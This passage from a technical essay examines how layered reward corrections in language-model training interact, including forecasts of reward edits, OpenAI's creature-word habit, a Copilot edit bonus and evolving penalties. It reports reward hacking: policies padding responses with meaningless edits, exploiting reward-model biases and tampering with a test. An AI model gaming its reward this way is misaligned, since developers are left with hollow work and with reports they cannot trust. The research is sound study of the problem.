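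Most of the difference between the two predictors comes from length. Prices explained 7% of the changes in length, and the covariance explained 84%. In both main versions that lowered the price of headers, the price predictor forecast shorter responses, but the responses grew longer. For headers, prices explained 87% of the changes and the covariance explained 71%. When the researchers added the price of ordinary content, measured by deleting a random sentence, the price predictor's overall share rose to 73%, so much of its weakness came from an incomplete list of features.

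Wang and colleagues then tested real upgrades. This was a stronger test because they kept the values of κ from the earlier runs and fitted nothing to the new ones. From three of the starting policies, they switched to reward models trained on more data. One Qwen model was trained on 80,000 pairs, and a second Qwen model and a Llama model on 20,000 each. The covariance predictor correctly predicted all seven directions that were consistent across the three policies, and it explained 66% of the response. Formatting and length rose under all three upgrades, as predicted, although under the Llama model the policy added about 3.5 times as many headers as predicted. The predictor also worked with GRPO, where it explained 75% of the response, compared with 55% for prices.

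The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that the formula for the optimum gives at this β. In a separate set of 400-step runs, formatting did level off, but dividing β by 4 multiplied the final change by only 1.9, while the formula predicts 4. Calculations that assume the optimum, including the summary and emoji examples, therefore overstate how far a policy moves in runs like these.

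### Two features that substitute for each other

A feature's effect on the reward can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues took 18,537 responses that contained list markers as well as headers or bold text, deleted one kind of formatting or both, and scored the results again. The table shows the average drop in score in standard deviations, and the last column is the proxy's drop minus the gold reward's.

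| Deleted | Drop in proxy reward | Drop in gold reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 | −0.139 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 | −0.016 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 | +0.269 |

Deleting the headers and bold text along with the list markers lowers the proxy score by 0.485. That is 0.283 more than the sum of the drops from deleting only the headers and bold text (0.174) and only the list markers (0.028). Once the headers and bold text are gone, deleting the list markers lowers the score by 0.311, about eleven times as much as when they are still there. If the list markers are deleted first, deleting the headers and bold text lowers it by 0.457 instead of 0.174. A response gets most of the credit for formatting as long as it has one of the two, so neither adds a fixed amount to the score that a developer could offset with a penalty.

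Part of the interaction may come from how the program deletes formatting. It joins the lines of each list into a paragraph only when it removes both kinds.

The gold reward shows the opposite pattern. Removing all formatting from the responses lowers it less than removing only headers and bold text. Removing only headers and bold text therefore widens the gap between proxy and gold reward by 0.139 standard deviations, while removing all formatting narrows it by 0.269. A developer who measured one deletion at a time could conclude that formatting did not contribute to the gap.

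The interaction also appeared in training. Headers and list markers tend to occur in the same responses, so their covariance implies that a higher reward for either should increase both. Raising the reward for headers did increase list markers early in training, by 0.27 standard deviations. But raising the reward for list markers reduced headers by 0.12 standard deviations, which fits the proxy's treatment of the two as substitutes. Both effects faded by step 200.

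### A quality forecast that reversed

Developers usually care more about whether a policy's answers improve than about how many headers it writes. The same covariance can forecast this if f is the gold reward, or the gap between proxy and gold reward, which Wang and colleagues call rent. Developers do not need to know in advance which features the policy will use to widen the gap.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six main versions almost perfectly by their effect on the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Over steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. In the table, "up" and "down" show the intended direction of the change in incentive, and the numbers are changes in the gap relative to the placebo.

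| Headers | List markers | Summaries | Resource lists | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | up | same | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| up | down | down | up | +0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| up | up | up | up | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| up | up | down | same | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| down | down | down | same | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| down | up | down | up | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |

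The version in the last row had the best forecast and the best early result, but it ended with the widest gap. Early results were a poor guide to late ones, so a short pilot run would have misled the developers as badly as the forecast. Almost all of the late change came from falling gold reward, while the policies' scores on the original proxy moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

The reversal happened again when the researchers equalized the spread of the rewards (from 1.00 early to −0.60 late) and when they used GRPO (from 0.89 to −0.83). These repeats used the same six combinations of incentives and three of the same starting policies, so they are good evidence that the reversal was not a fluke of training, but weaker evidence that other edits would behave the same way.

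The three real upgrades kept their forecast order both early and at step 200, with the gap narrowing most under the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs and least under the Llama model. Wang and colleagues point out that none of the upgrades lowered the penalty for headers. The order may also have held because the forecasts were larger. The forecasts for the upgrades with the largest and smallest effects were −0.065 and −0.033, while those for the six versions were all within 0.009 of zero, where later drift could more easily reorder them. With only three upgrades, the correct order could also be luck, although the forecast direction was right in all nine cases.

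In an exploratory analysis, the late widening of the gap correlated with how far each policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Policies moved furthest after a cut in the reward for headers, and the number of headers eventually fell two to three times as much as forecast. The researchers then ran a planned test with equal cuts and increases in the reward for formatting. The policy again moved further after the cuts in all nine comparisons, but this time greater distance did not come with a matching fall in gold reward. The cause of the reversal is therefore still unknown.

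The forecast did better on the kinds of corrections developers actually add. Wang and colleagues applied it to 13 corrections from the earlier audit study, mostly length penalties and random checks against the gold reward. Its ranking of their effects on the gap correlated with the observed ranking over 150 steps at 0.91 to 0.99. For gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. The researchers already knew the outcomes, but the calculation had no parameters to adjust to fit them.

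### From layered rewards to uncertain motives

These limits contribute to a broader argument that as developers add layers to a correction cascade, they can infer less and less from the reward about the motives the model has learned. A motive here is the internal pattern that produces a behavior and would carry it into new situations. The argument has three premises.

Developers cannot infer the combined incentive from the individual rewards, because of interactions like the one between headers and list markers and because rewards can be correlated. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* gives a formula for how correlation changes the weights that developers choose. If Σ is the rewards' correlation matrix and w is the vector of chosen weights, the weights on the rewards' uncorrelated components are Σ^(1/2)w. For example, if two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.2 and a correlation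 of 0.6, the weights on the uncorrelated components are 1.01 and 0.51, so the ratio falls from five to one to about two to one.

The training algorithm can also hide differences between reward totals. Suppose a response can earn 1 point on each of two rewards, and GRPO compares two responses. *GDPO* points out that totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so the update is no larger when the better response meets both goals than when it meets one. *GDPO* also reports that when one goal is much easier than the other, a model often concentrates on the easy one however the rewards are weighted.

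The second premise is that a reward's effect depends on what the policy currently produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. They also showed that how widely the same reward model's scores vary can differ greatly between policies. They proved this only for simplified policies in which every response has its own parameter, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory.

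Wang and colleagues found that the incentive can change within a single run. In the test with equal price cuts and rises, they took new samples at step 400 and recalculated the covariance between formatting and the edit. With β at 0.02, the incentive to drop formatting after a price cut had doubled. With β at 0.005, it had changed sign for all three starting policies, so a reward model built to discourage formatting now encouraged it, relative to the placebo, although its parameters had not changed. The policies' responses had become 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo's, but the researchers do not know why the sign changed.

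The third premise is that several motives can fit the total reward, even when that reward is fully known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, bases its behavioral selection model on the principle that training favors internal patterns whose behavior causes them to be selected. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. It also says that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

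*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) frames the problem statistically, as whether observers can uniquely infer a reward function from behavior. Two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training but encourage very different behavior when conditions change. The problem is milder on the training prompts, where observers can infer the reward of each response from an optimal policy, up to a constant for each prompt. They can't do this for prompts where training gave no reward, and real runs stop short of the optimum.

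The arithmetic game in which a model could tamper with its test provides some evidence. When Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation prompting, the model cheated in nearly 100% of its responses during training but almost never once they removed the added line. When they trained it with the same reward but without that line, it cheated at nearly the same rate during training and almost as often afterward.

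Because the prompts differed, the example shows that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns, but not that identical training can produce two different motives. The method was also less reliable on the LeetCode problems, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the method's effect to training with any fixed prompt.

The third premise applies to a single reward as much as to a cascade, so the argument also depends on whether adding layers makes matters worse. Sometimes it does. Suppose a reward favors flattery, and developers correct this by adding a classifier that penalizes flattery. A policy that stops flattering users in training may have learned to avoid flattery or to avoid whatever the classifier flags. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the training responses, policies of either kind earn the same reward, but they could behave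 differently in a language the classifier does not cover. With three such corrections and two explanations for each, there are eight possible combinations of what the policy learned.

A new layer can also rule out motives. Before a penalty on flattery is added, a policy that seeks users' approval and one that tries to answer well can earn the same reward whenever good answers also please users. An accurate penalty gives the two policies different scores. Whether a correction makes a model's motives more or less certain therefore depends on what it measures and how accurately.

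### How much the forecasts answer

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are the best evidence against the first premise. Their forecasts of the effects of edits were more accurate without a complete list of the features that the reward model favored than with one. They did not need to separate out correlations and interactions, because the change in total reward already includes them. In the main experiment, the rewards for up to four features changed at once, much as they would if a team introduced several corrections together.

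Bhalla and colleagues obtained a similar result from preference data. They measured which groups of internal features were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and used this to forecast how the model's responses would change after DPO. The forecast explained 90% of the variation in the changes across the whole dataset, while forecasts for particular kinds of prompts explained 58%. The analysis also showed that the data favored compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests. Developers could have found this preference in the data before training, even though nobody had written a reward term for compliance.

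Wang and colleagues only partly answer the second premise. Sampling from the current policy takes its behavior into account, and developers can repeat the calculation at a checkpoint. This measures how the incentive has changed by then, but the researchers cannot yet forecast the change before training. For the six main versions, accounting for this change made the difference between choosing the best edit and choosing the worst. They also tested only one edit at a time, starting from policies trained on the original proxy. In a cascade, developers tune each correction to a policy that earlier corrections have changed, and forecast errors could add up across the series. The policy was small, and the researchers evaluated it on prompts from the same dataset they had trained it on.

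The forecasts do not address the third premise. The covariance depends only on sampled responses and their scores, so two models that give the same responses to the sampled prompts with the same probabilities have identical forecasts, whatever produced the responses. A team could therefore predict correctly that a penalty will halve flattery in training and still not know whether the model will flatter users in situations that training did not cover.

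Researchers can study some of that uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) asks which actions an agent could still take in a new environment, given its observed behavior, and aims for a range of predictions instead of one. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that to separate motives that produce the same behavior, researchers also need evidence from the model's internal activity and from experiments that put those motives in conflict.

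## What it costs to remove a correction

Developers can delete a reward term from the training code in a minute, but the deletion does not change any model they have already trained. To remove a correction properly, they have to find out which component causes the behavior they dislike and test which of the surrounding corrections are still needed, since some may be offsetting each other. If a policy still follows the old incentive, they have to retrain it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If earlier models wrote some of the fine-tuning data, they also have to clean that data, or the next model will learn the behavior by imitation.

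### Testing which corrections are still needed

If a recipe has k corrections and each can be on or off, there are 2^k possible recipes and k(k − 1)/2 pairs of corrections. Eight corrections give 256 recipes and 28 pairs, and testing each recipe takes a training run.

Removing one correction at a time takes the fewest runs. For eight corrections it takes nine, including one with the full recipe. This method can mislead the team when two corrections fix the same problem. Suppose a policy flatters users in 40% of its responses without any correction, and in 10% with correction A, correction B or both. Removing either A or B alone leaves the rate at 10%. If the team trusted these results and removed both, the rate would return to 40%. In an improvement deadlock, the method errs in the opposite direction and makes each individual removal look harmful. Also testing the removal of each pair would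 reveal the overlap between A and B, but it would bring the total to 37 runs.

A fractional factorial design, like the one Wang and colleagues used to test four features with eight reward models, needs fewer runs because it switches several corrections at once, but it mixes up some effects with others. Suppose the recipe also has a correction C, which has no effect on flattery. Testing all combinations of A, B and C would take eight runs, but the team does only these four:

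| A | B | C | Responses that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | 40% |
| on | off | off | 10% |
| off | on | off | 10% |
| on | on | on | 10% |

Flattery averages 25% in the two runs with C and 10% in the two without it. The overlap between A and B causes this 15-point difference, but no analysis of these four runs can separate the interaction between A and B from the effect of C, because C is on exactly when A and B are both on or both off.

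For eight corrections, a standard design with 16 runs avoids this mistake. It separates the effect of each correction from the interactions between pairs, provided interactions among three or more corrections are negligible. But it sorts the 28 pairs into seven groups of four and measures only the combined interaction of each group. If one group shows a large effect, the team needs more runs to find the responsible pair. The standard design that separates all 28 pairs takes 64 runs.

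Repeating the runs multiplies these numbers, and a few repeats can still miss a failure. If a recipe fails in 40% of runs, as screening did in Wong and colleagues' longer experiments, a team that runs it three times has a 22% chance of seeing no failure.

Published tests usually cover only a few combinations of corrections. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) adds a criteria-based score for reasoning and a length penalty to an outcome reward. Responses shrank to almost nothing without either addition, grew until training became unstable when only the reasoning score was added, and stayed steady in length with both. The penalty is therefore needed as long as the reasoning score is in use. But each run used the same reward terms from the start, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if developers stopped applying the penalty to a model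 already trained with it.

### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward whose effects spread far beyond the setting it was designed for. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation score dropped and no training metric spiked, so the developers had no specific change to suspect. In November 2025, after users complained that the new model was overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

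The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the creature words were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

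The developers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That percentage is a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not give the size of the score advantage. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the creature words, because a response that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the response again would be a stricter test. The search was still comparatively easy, because a program can count a word. About four months passed between the first check and OpenAI's first repair, which gives some idea of how long finding the cause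 can take, although OpenAI did not treat the problem as urgent at first.

The reward applied only when the training prompt specified the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If the frequency doubled from 10% to 20% in Nerdy responses, for example, it might double from 0.1% to 0.2% in the others. The second increase is far smaller in absolute terms, but it affects the 97.5% of responses that don't involve the personality.

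The habit could also spread through training data, because OpenAI uses some of its models' responses for supervised fine-tuning, and later models can imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin." It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were habitual words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many examples it found or how much of the spread came from reused data. Even a few examples can matter, as the cheating examples in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data did, though the reward in that case also favored cheating.

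OpenAI's first repair was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. This required no retraining, because it removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly and left the model's weights alone. It was also a rough test of how much the personality contributed. OpenAI then removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. The filtering probably took little work, because developers can search for a list of words. Filtering out flattery would require a classifier, which would make some errors.

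GPT-5.5 shows how burdensome retraining can be. Its training began before OpenAI found out why its models overused creature words, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed the habit while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt instead of retraining the model. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt and told the model never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

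The instruction is easy to remove, and OpenAI published a short command that does so for users who want the goblin references. But the instruction is also a new layer. Once a later model has lost the habit, it will serve no purpose, and someone will have to remember why it was added.

The main gap in OpenAI's account is in testing. The company does not report any training runs that left out one repair at a time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the data still needed filtering once the reward was gone. OpenAI introduced the Nerdy reward to support a feature, not to suppress a behavior, so it was not strictly a correction. Finding a correction and undoing its effects would take much the same effort.

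### The edit bonus in GitHub Copilot

Microsoft removed a reward much more easily while developing a model for GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by the company's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes the model, which suggests a programmer's next edits as they type. One response can contain several edits, and the editor can store the later ones and show them without calling the model again. Early versions mostly suggested a single edit, so the developers tried adding a reward for suggesting more.

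A language model judge scored the quality of each response from 0 to 1. One version of the reward added 0.1 for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, provided the format was acceptable and the quality score was at least 0.7. It subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. Suppose a response with one good edit has a quality score of 0.8, so its reward is 0.7. If the model adds two pointless comments and the judge lowers the quality score to 0.7, the reward rises to 0.9. The quality requirement does not prevent this padding, because the padded response still meets it.

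In another version, the developers raised the quality score to the fourth power and then applied smaller adjustments. If the judge detected the padding, the single edit would receive a reward of 0.38 and the padded response 0.34, so padding would no longer increase the reward. If the judge did not detect it and left the quality score at 0.8, the padded response would receive 0.51.

The developers also tried a gate that set the reward for an edit to zero when its score fell below a minimum. In some variants, the gate checked the score after the bonus was added, so the bonus could lift a mediocre response over the minimum. Even a gate on quality alone would let through a good edit paired with a trivial one.

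Models trained with the bonus learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The developers compared nine candidate models trained with some form of the bonus and nine without. The median number of edits per response was 1.41 with the bonus and 1.33 without. On the team's main offline benchmark, the median acceptance rate was 30.7% with the bonus and 34.4% without, and invalid edits were more common with it (0.73% against 0.56%). The median rejection rate was slightly better with the bonus (21.6% against 23.0%). The two groups also differed in other ways, so the team makes no statistical claims about the bonus, but it found the pattern convincing enough to remove the bonus from the grader.

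Removing the bonus took less work than in OpenAI's case on all four counts. The developers were already testing the bonus as an experiment, so it was an obvious possible cause when the pointless edits appeared. They could compare candidates they had already trained, and a rough comparison was enough because they could easily restore the bonus if they were wrong. They didn't need to retrain a released model because nine candidates without the bonus already existed. The report does not mention any outputs from the bonus-trained models entering later training data. That could have happened if the bonus had stayed longer, since the team builds some of its training examples by repairing its models' invalid outputs.

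The bonus had also become unnecessary. The developers wanted about 1.3 edits per response, to balance the benefit of stored edits against the risk of invalid ones. They reached this target by changing the mix of fine-tuning examples, and the final model of the project's first phase still averaged 1.30 after reinforcement learning.

Some removals in the project had side effects. The developers decided not to penalize edits that were correct but inefficiently expressed. Models trained without this penalty produced more such edits but generally scored higher on code completion. The developers accepted this because users would not see the inefficiency.

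Other corrections in the same project would be harder to remove. The main grader often missed a recurring error in how the model inserted code, so the developers added a second grader for that error and repeated 355 corrected examples five times in the training data. In the project's second phase, they added a large amount of code-completion data. To keep it from outweighing the corrected examples, they repeated those examples fifty times, which raised their share of the data from 2.7% to 9.9%. The larger share of completion examples also led the model to repeat the line before the cursor, so the developers added a rule against that. The published results do not separate the effect of the second grader from that of the repeated examples, so a developer would have to run new tests to drop either one.

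### Retraining and the return of old behavior

When developers delete a reward that encouraged a habit, further training does not necessarily remove the habit. Suppose a verbal tic appears in 1% of a model's responses, and a reward of 2 points with β at 1 raises it to 7%. The developers then delete the reward and begin a new training stage with the current model as the reference policy. The KL penalty now holds the tic at 7%, because nothing else in the reward discourages it. If they use the original model as the reference instead, the optimum returns to 1%, but the KL penalty also pulls the model back toward its original behavior in everything else that the current reward does not cover. A new penalty on the tic would also work, but it would add another layer.

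Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested how well a penalty works once a habit has formed. Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos by rewarding correct answers, and measured how often its answers stayed the same after the video's frames were shuffled, a sign that the model was not using the order of events. Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers rose from 0.75–0.78 to about 0.91, mostly between training steps 16 and 24.

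Xu then took checkpoints from this run and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty on correct answers that did not change when the frames were shuffled. The penalty brought the share down to 0.60 when it started before the rise, but left it between 0.78 and 0.88 when it started after the behavior was established. The late penalty may have needed more time, because in a 150-step run that used the same penalty from the beginning, the share climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. The study covers only one model. It also does not show whether the behavior returns when a penalty is removed, because Xu did not raise the penalty and then lower it again.

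No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a penalty until the penalized behavior became rare, then removed only the penalty and continued training with the rest of the reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment but reports no results. A model would first learn to respect a rule through human feedback, then train in an environment that rewards only task completion. The researchers would count how many exposures it takes to reverse the model's behavior and measure how long the model goes before its first violation. They would also train in the opposite order to measure how much feedback it takes to undo behavior learned from the task reward.

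In theory, if the component that caused the behavior is still in the reward, removing the correction should bring the behavior back, as happened with closing summaries in the earlier example. If that component is gone too, nothing in the reward pushes the behavior back up.

The closest published test is *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which trained two reasoning models on mathematics and rewarded only correct answers given within a length limit. In each 640-step cycle, the researchers lowered the limit from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and then raised it again. The table shows average response length and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, before training and in the third cycle.

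| Model | Before training | Limit tightened | Limit relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 12,333 tokens, 28.2% | 7,093 tokens, 40.4% | 10,049 tokens, 43.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,306 tokens, 53.5% | 6,122 tokens, 56.1% | 8,585 tokens, 57.1% |

In both models, more than half of the lost length came back. The word "wait", which often marks where a model checks its reasoning, also came back in the smaller model. Length reached its highest and lowest points 100 to 200 steps after the limit did, so a team that checked the model 50 steps after relaxing a correction could easily miss the change.

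The experiment only partly shows what happens when a penalty is removed, because the researchers never lifted the limit entirely. Some of the recovered reasoning was probably useful, since accuracy rose along with length. The smaller model also ended each cycle at about the same length but with higher accuracy.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, deleted penalties while training continued. In their system, a language model reads samples of the policy's responses every five steps and can add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it. The researchers ran it for 200 steps on clinical counseling, where it created 20 penalties, and on creative writing, where it created 15. Only one of the 35, a penalty for excessive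 length in stories, had to be reintroduced. The system added it at step 25 and again at step 45.

This is encouraging, but one in 35 is not the rate at which behaviors returned. Some of the most common habits never disappeared, so the system never dropped their penalties. A returning habit could also be counted as a new one. In the counseling run, the system added a penalty at step 25 for explaining the science behind an exercise at unwanted length, and others at steps 102, 162 and 177 for very similar lecturing. It was supposed to reject any penalty that an active one already covered, so either it had dropped the earlier penalties or it classified the later behavior as different.

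A behavior's absence from one batch is also weak evidence that its penalty is no longer needed. Even if the system checks all 512 responses in a batch, a habit that occurs in one response per thousand will be absent from about 60% of batches. A mistaken deletion does little harm here because the system keeps looking for bad habits and can restore the penalty, but a team that removes a penalty shortly before release has no such safeguard.

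A suppressed behavior may return because the model can still produce it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar with six ways of writing each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but they could still interpret those forms in the preceding text and predict what came next almost as well as possible. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that had learned two languages and was then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

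The time needed to suppress a form was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time needed to forget it was inversely proportional to the square of that rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time to suppress a form and quadruple the time to forget it. Post-training often uses low learning rates and fairly short runs, so it may suppress many behaviors without erasing what the model needs to produce them. The grammar experiments used supervised fine-tuning and no penalties, so they are evidence only that a behavior could return after developers remove a penalty.

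## Managing corrections or repairing the original reward

Sculley and colleagues suggested two ways to avoid a correction cascade. A team can train the original model to handle the new case by adding inputs that distinguish that case from the old one, or it can accept the extra work of building a separate model. Either way, no model is trained to correct another's output, so the team can improve one model without disrupting another.

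In the example with closing summaries, the first remedy would be to retrain the reward model until it gives summaries the correct 1 point on tutorials and nothing elsewhere. The penalty and the bonus would then be unnecessary. The second remedy would be to train a separate reward model on preferences about tutorials and use it only for tutorial prompts. DeepSeek did something similar with R1's separate helpfulness and safety models. A separate model needs its own preference data, and it would leave the first model's error on ordinary questions in place.

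Both remedies take longer than adding a penalty, so researchers have tried several other methods. One way to compare them is by what a developer would have to retune after improving the reward model. A method can remove the corrections' dependence on the reward model, manage it by keeping the corrections up to date, or move it to another component. Gates and screening leave the dependence in place, because a gate's threshold and a classifier's errors still have to suit the rewards used with them.

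### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues' system of evolving penalties, manages the dependence. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 responses, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores and whether each score is above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for undesirable patterns in the above-average responses, because training already discourages the others. If it finds the same pattern on at least two prompts, it writes a penalty in plain English, adding at most one per round.

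A smaller model, the judge, then checks every training response against the whole list. The reward becomes

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training does not wait for it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In counseling, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, which were scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The researchers measured quality with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counseling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100). In the table, "late in training" means the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

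| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Late in training | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, quality peaked and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Stopping the uncorrected counseling run at its best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point difference. But the policy trained with penalties was better late in training than the uncorrected policy was at its best, so the penalties did more than prevent a decline. This is the strongest evidence so far that a reward with many penalties can work well.

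The model that wrote the penalties also scored both benchmarks, so its scores might have favored policies trained with those penalties. Two other judges rated the same counseling conversations and found late differences of 0.46 and 0.64, so this bias is unlikely to explain the counseling result. The researchers did not repeat the check for writing. The counseling result also comes from only one run with penalties and one without.

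The table sorts the 20 counseling penalties by kind and gives the training step at which the system accepted each one.

| Kind of habit | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Unrequested explanation | The science behind an activity (25), the clinical reasons for a tool (57), short lectures about symptoms (102), how a technique works (162), long explanations before a proposal (177) |
| Awkward questions | Elaborate hypothetical framing (15), several questions at once (37), menus of options (97), hedged wording (112) |
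| Restating and interpreting | Insights the patient has not expressed (5), long restatements before a question (30), elaborate paraphrases (117) |
| Disclaimers and reassurance | Disclaimers before an observation (87), assurances that a task is no burden (167), assurances that it need not go perfectly (182) |
| Style and direction | Filler openings (47), commentary on the conversation itself (62), unprompted turns to the future (72), constant em dashes (152), overly detailed instructions (187) |

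Most of these habits do little harm in a single reply, but without penalties they spread. By the end of training, about 60% of the uncorrected policy's counseling replies began with "Okay," and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic." Its counseling replies triggered more than four of the 20 penalties on average, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with the penalties. This comparison omits habits that are not on the list. The largest gain on MindEval was in the criterion for natural, unformulaic communication, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66 late in training. The other four criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35.

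The penalties are easy to review because each is a sentence or two long. A clinician could reasonably object to some of them, such as the penalties on disclaimers and hedged questions, which discourage a counselor from checking an interpretation with the patient. Those penalties also encourage confident wording, which many reward models already favor.

If the developers switch to a new reward model, Dynalize can build a new list of penalties for it, so nobody has to work out which old ones still apply. But it doesn't adjust the strength of the penalties. The researchers used 0.5 for both tasks, although the two reward models need not have the same scale. Overlapping penalties also add up, so a long, unrequested explanation of a breathing exercise could trigger all five penalties in the first row and lose 2.5 points.

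Another weakness is the rule for retiring penalties, which drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it. The rule depends on whether a habit still occurs, not on whether the reward model still favors it. If half of a model's ordinary responses end with a summary, a penalty on summaries would stay active even after the developers repaired the reward model. Because the most common habits persisted, the list of penalties tended to grow. A developer could find outdated penalties by measuring how much deleting each habit from a response lowers the reward model's score.

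### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tried Sculley's first remedy. They used the counseling penalties to build about 15,000 new preference pairs and added them to the roughly 30,000 examples that had trained the original reward model. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one. The preferred reply also had to score above the 75th percentile under the original reward model.

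Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the usual test, from 78.48% to 78.61%, though a fixed test set could not have shown how a policy would respond to it. When the researchers trained a policy on the retrained model without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward-model score increased. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

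The system found 15 penalties for the retrained reward model. The researchers describe these as mostly different from the first 20 and conclude that a policy will probably find new ways to exploit a corrected reward model. But judging by the penalties' descriptions, at least six repeat earlier ones. Two concern asking several questions at once, and others concern menus of options, long restatements and unrequested clinical explanations. So retraining did not fully remove even the biases it targeted. Two of the new penalties are for replies that say too little, such as a bare "Night." at the end of a conversation. The new pairs may have overcorrected, since many of the original penalties were for saying too much.

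The way the researchers chose the pairs may have contributed. Preferred replies had to score well with the original reward model, so any of its biases that the penalties didn't cover could pass into the new data. Asking psychologists to compare the replies would have avoided this, but it would have cost much more.

More data can help when the labels come from a better source. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the audit study by Wang and colleagues, trained reward models on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 pairs labeled by the gold reward. Each reward model then selected the best of 64 responses. The gold reward did not support 42% of the resulting score gain with 5,000 pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Selection puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does, so these figures probably understate how much a policy could exploit.

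When retraining works, it removes the dependence because no penalty is left to retune. Developers still have to delete any penalties tuned to the old reward model at the same time, or they will run into the deadlock described earlier.

### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit a reward model without retraining it. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, uses the list of numbers, h, that the network computes for a response just before it produces the score. To find the part of h that represents length, they take the average h for long correct answers and subtract the average for short ones. They scale the result to length one and call it p. For each new response they then compute

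edited h = h − α(p · h)p,

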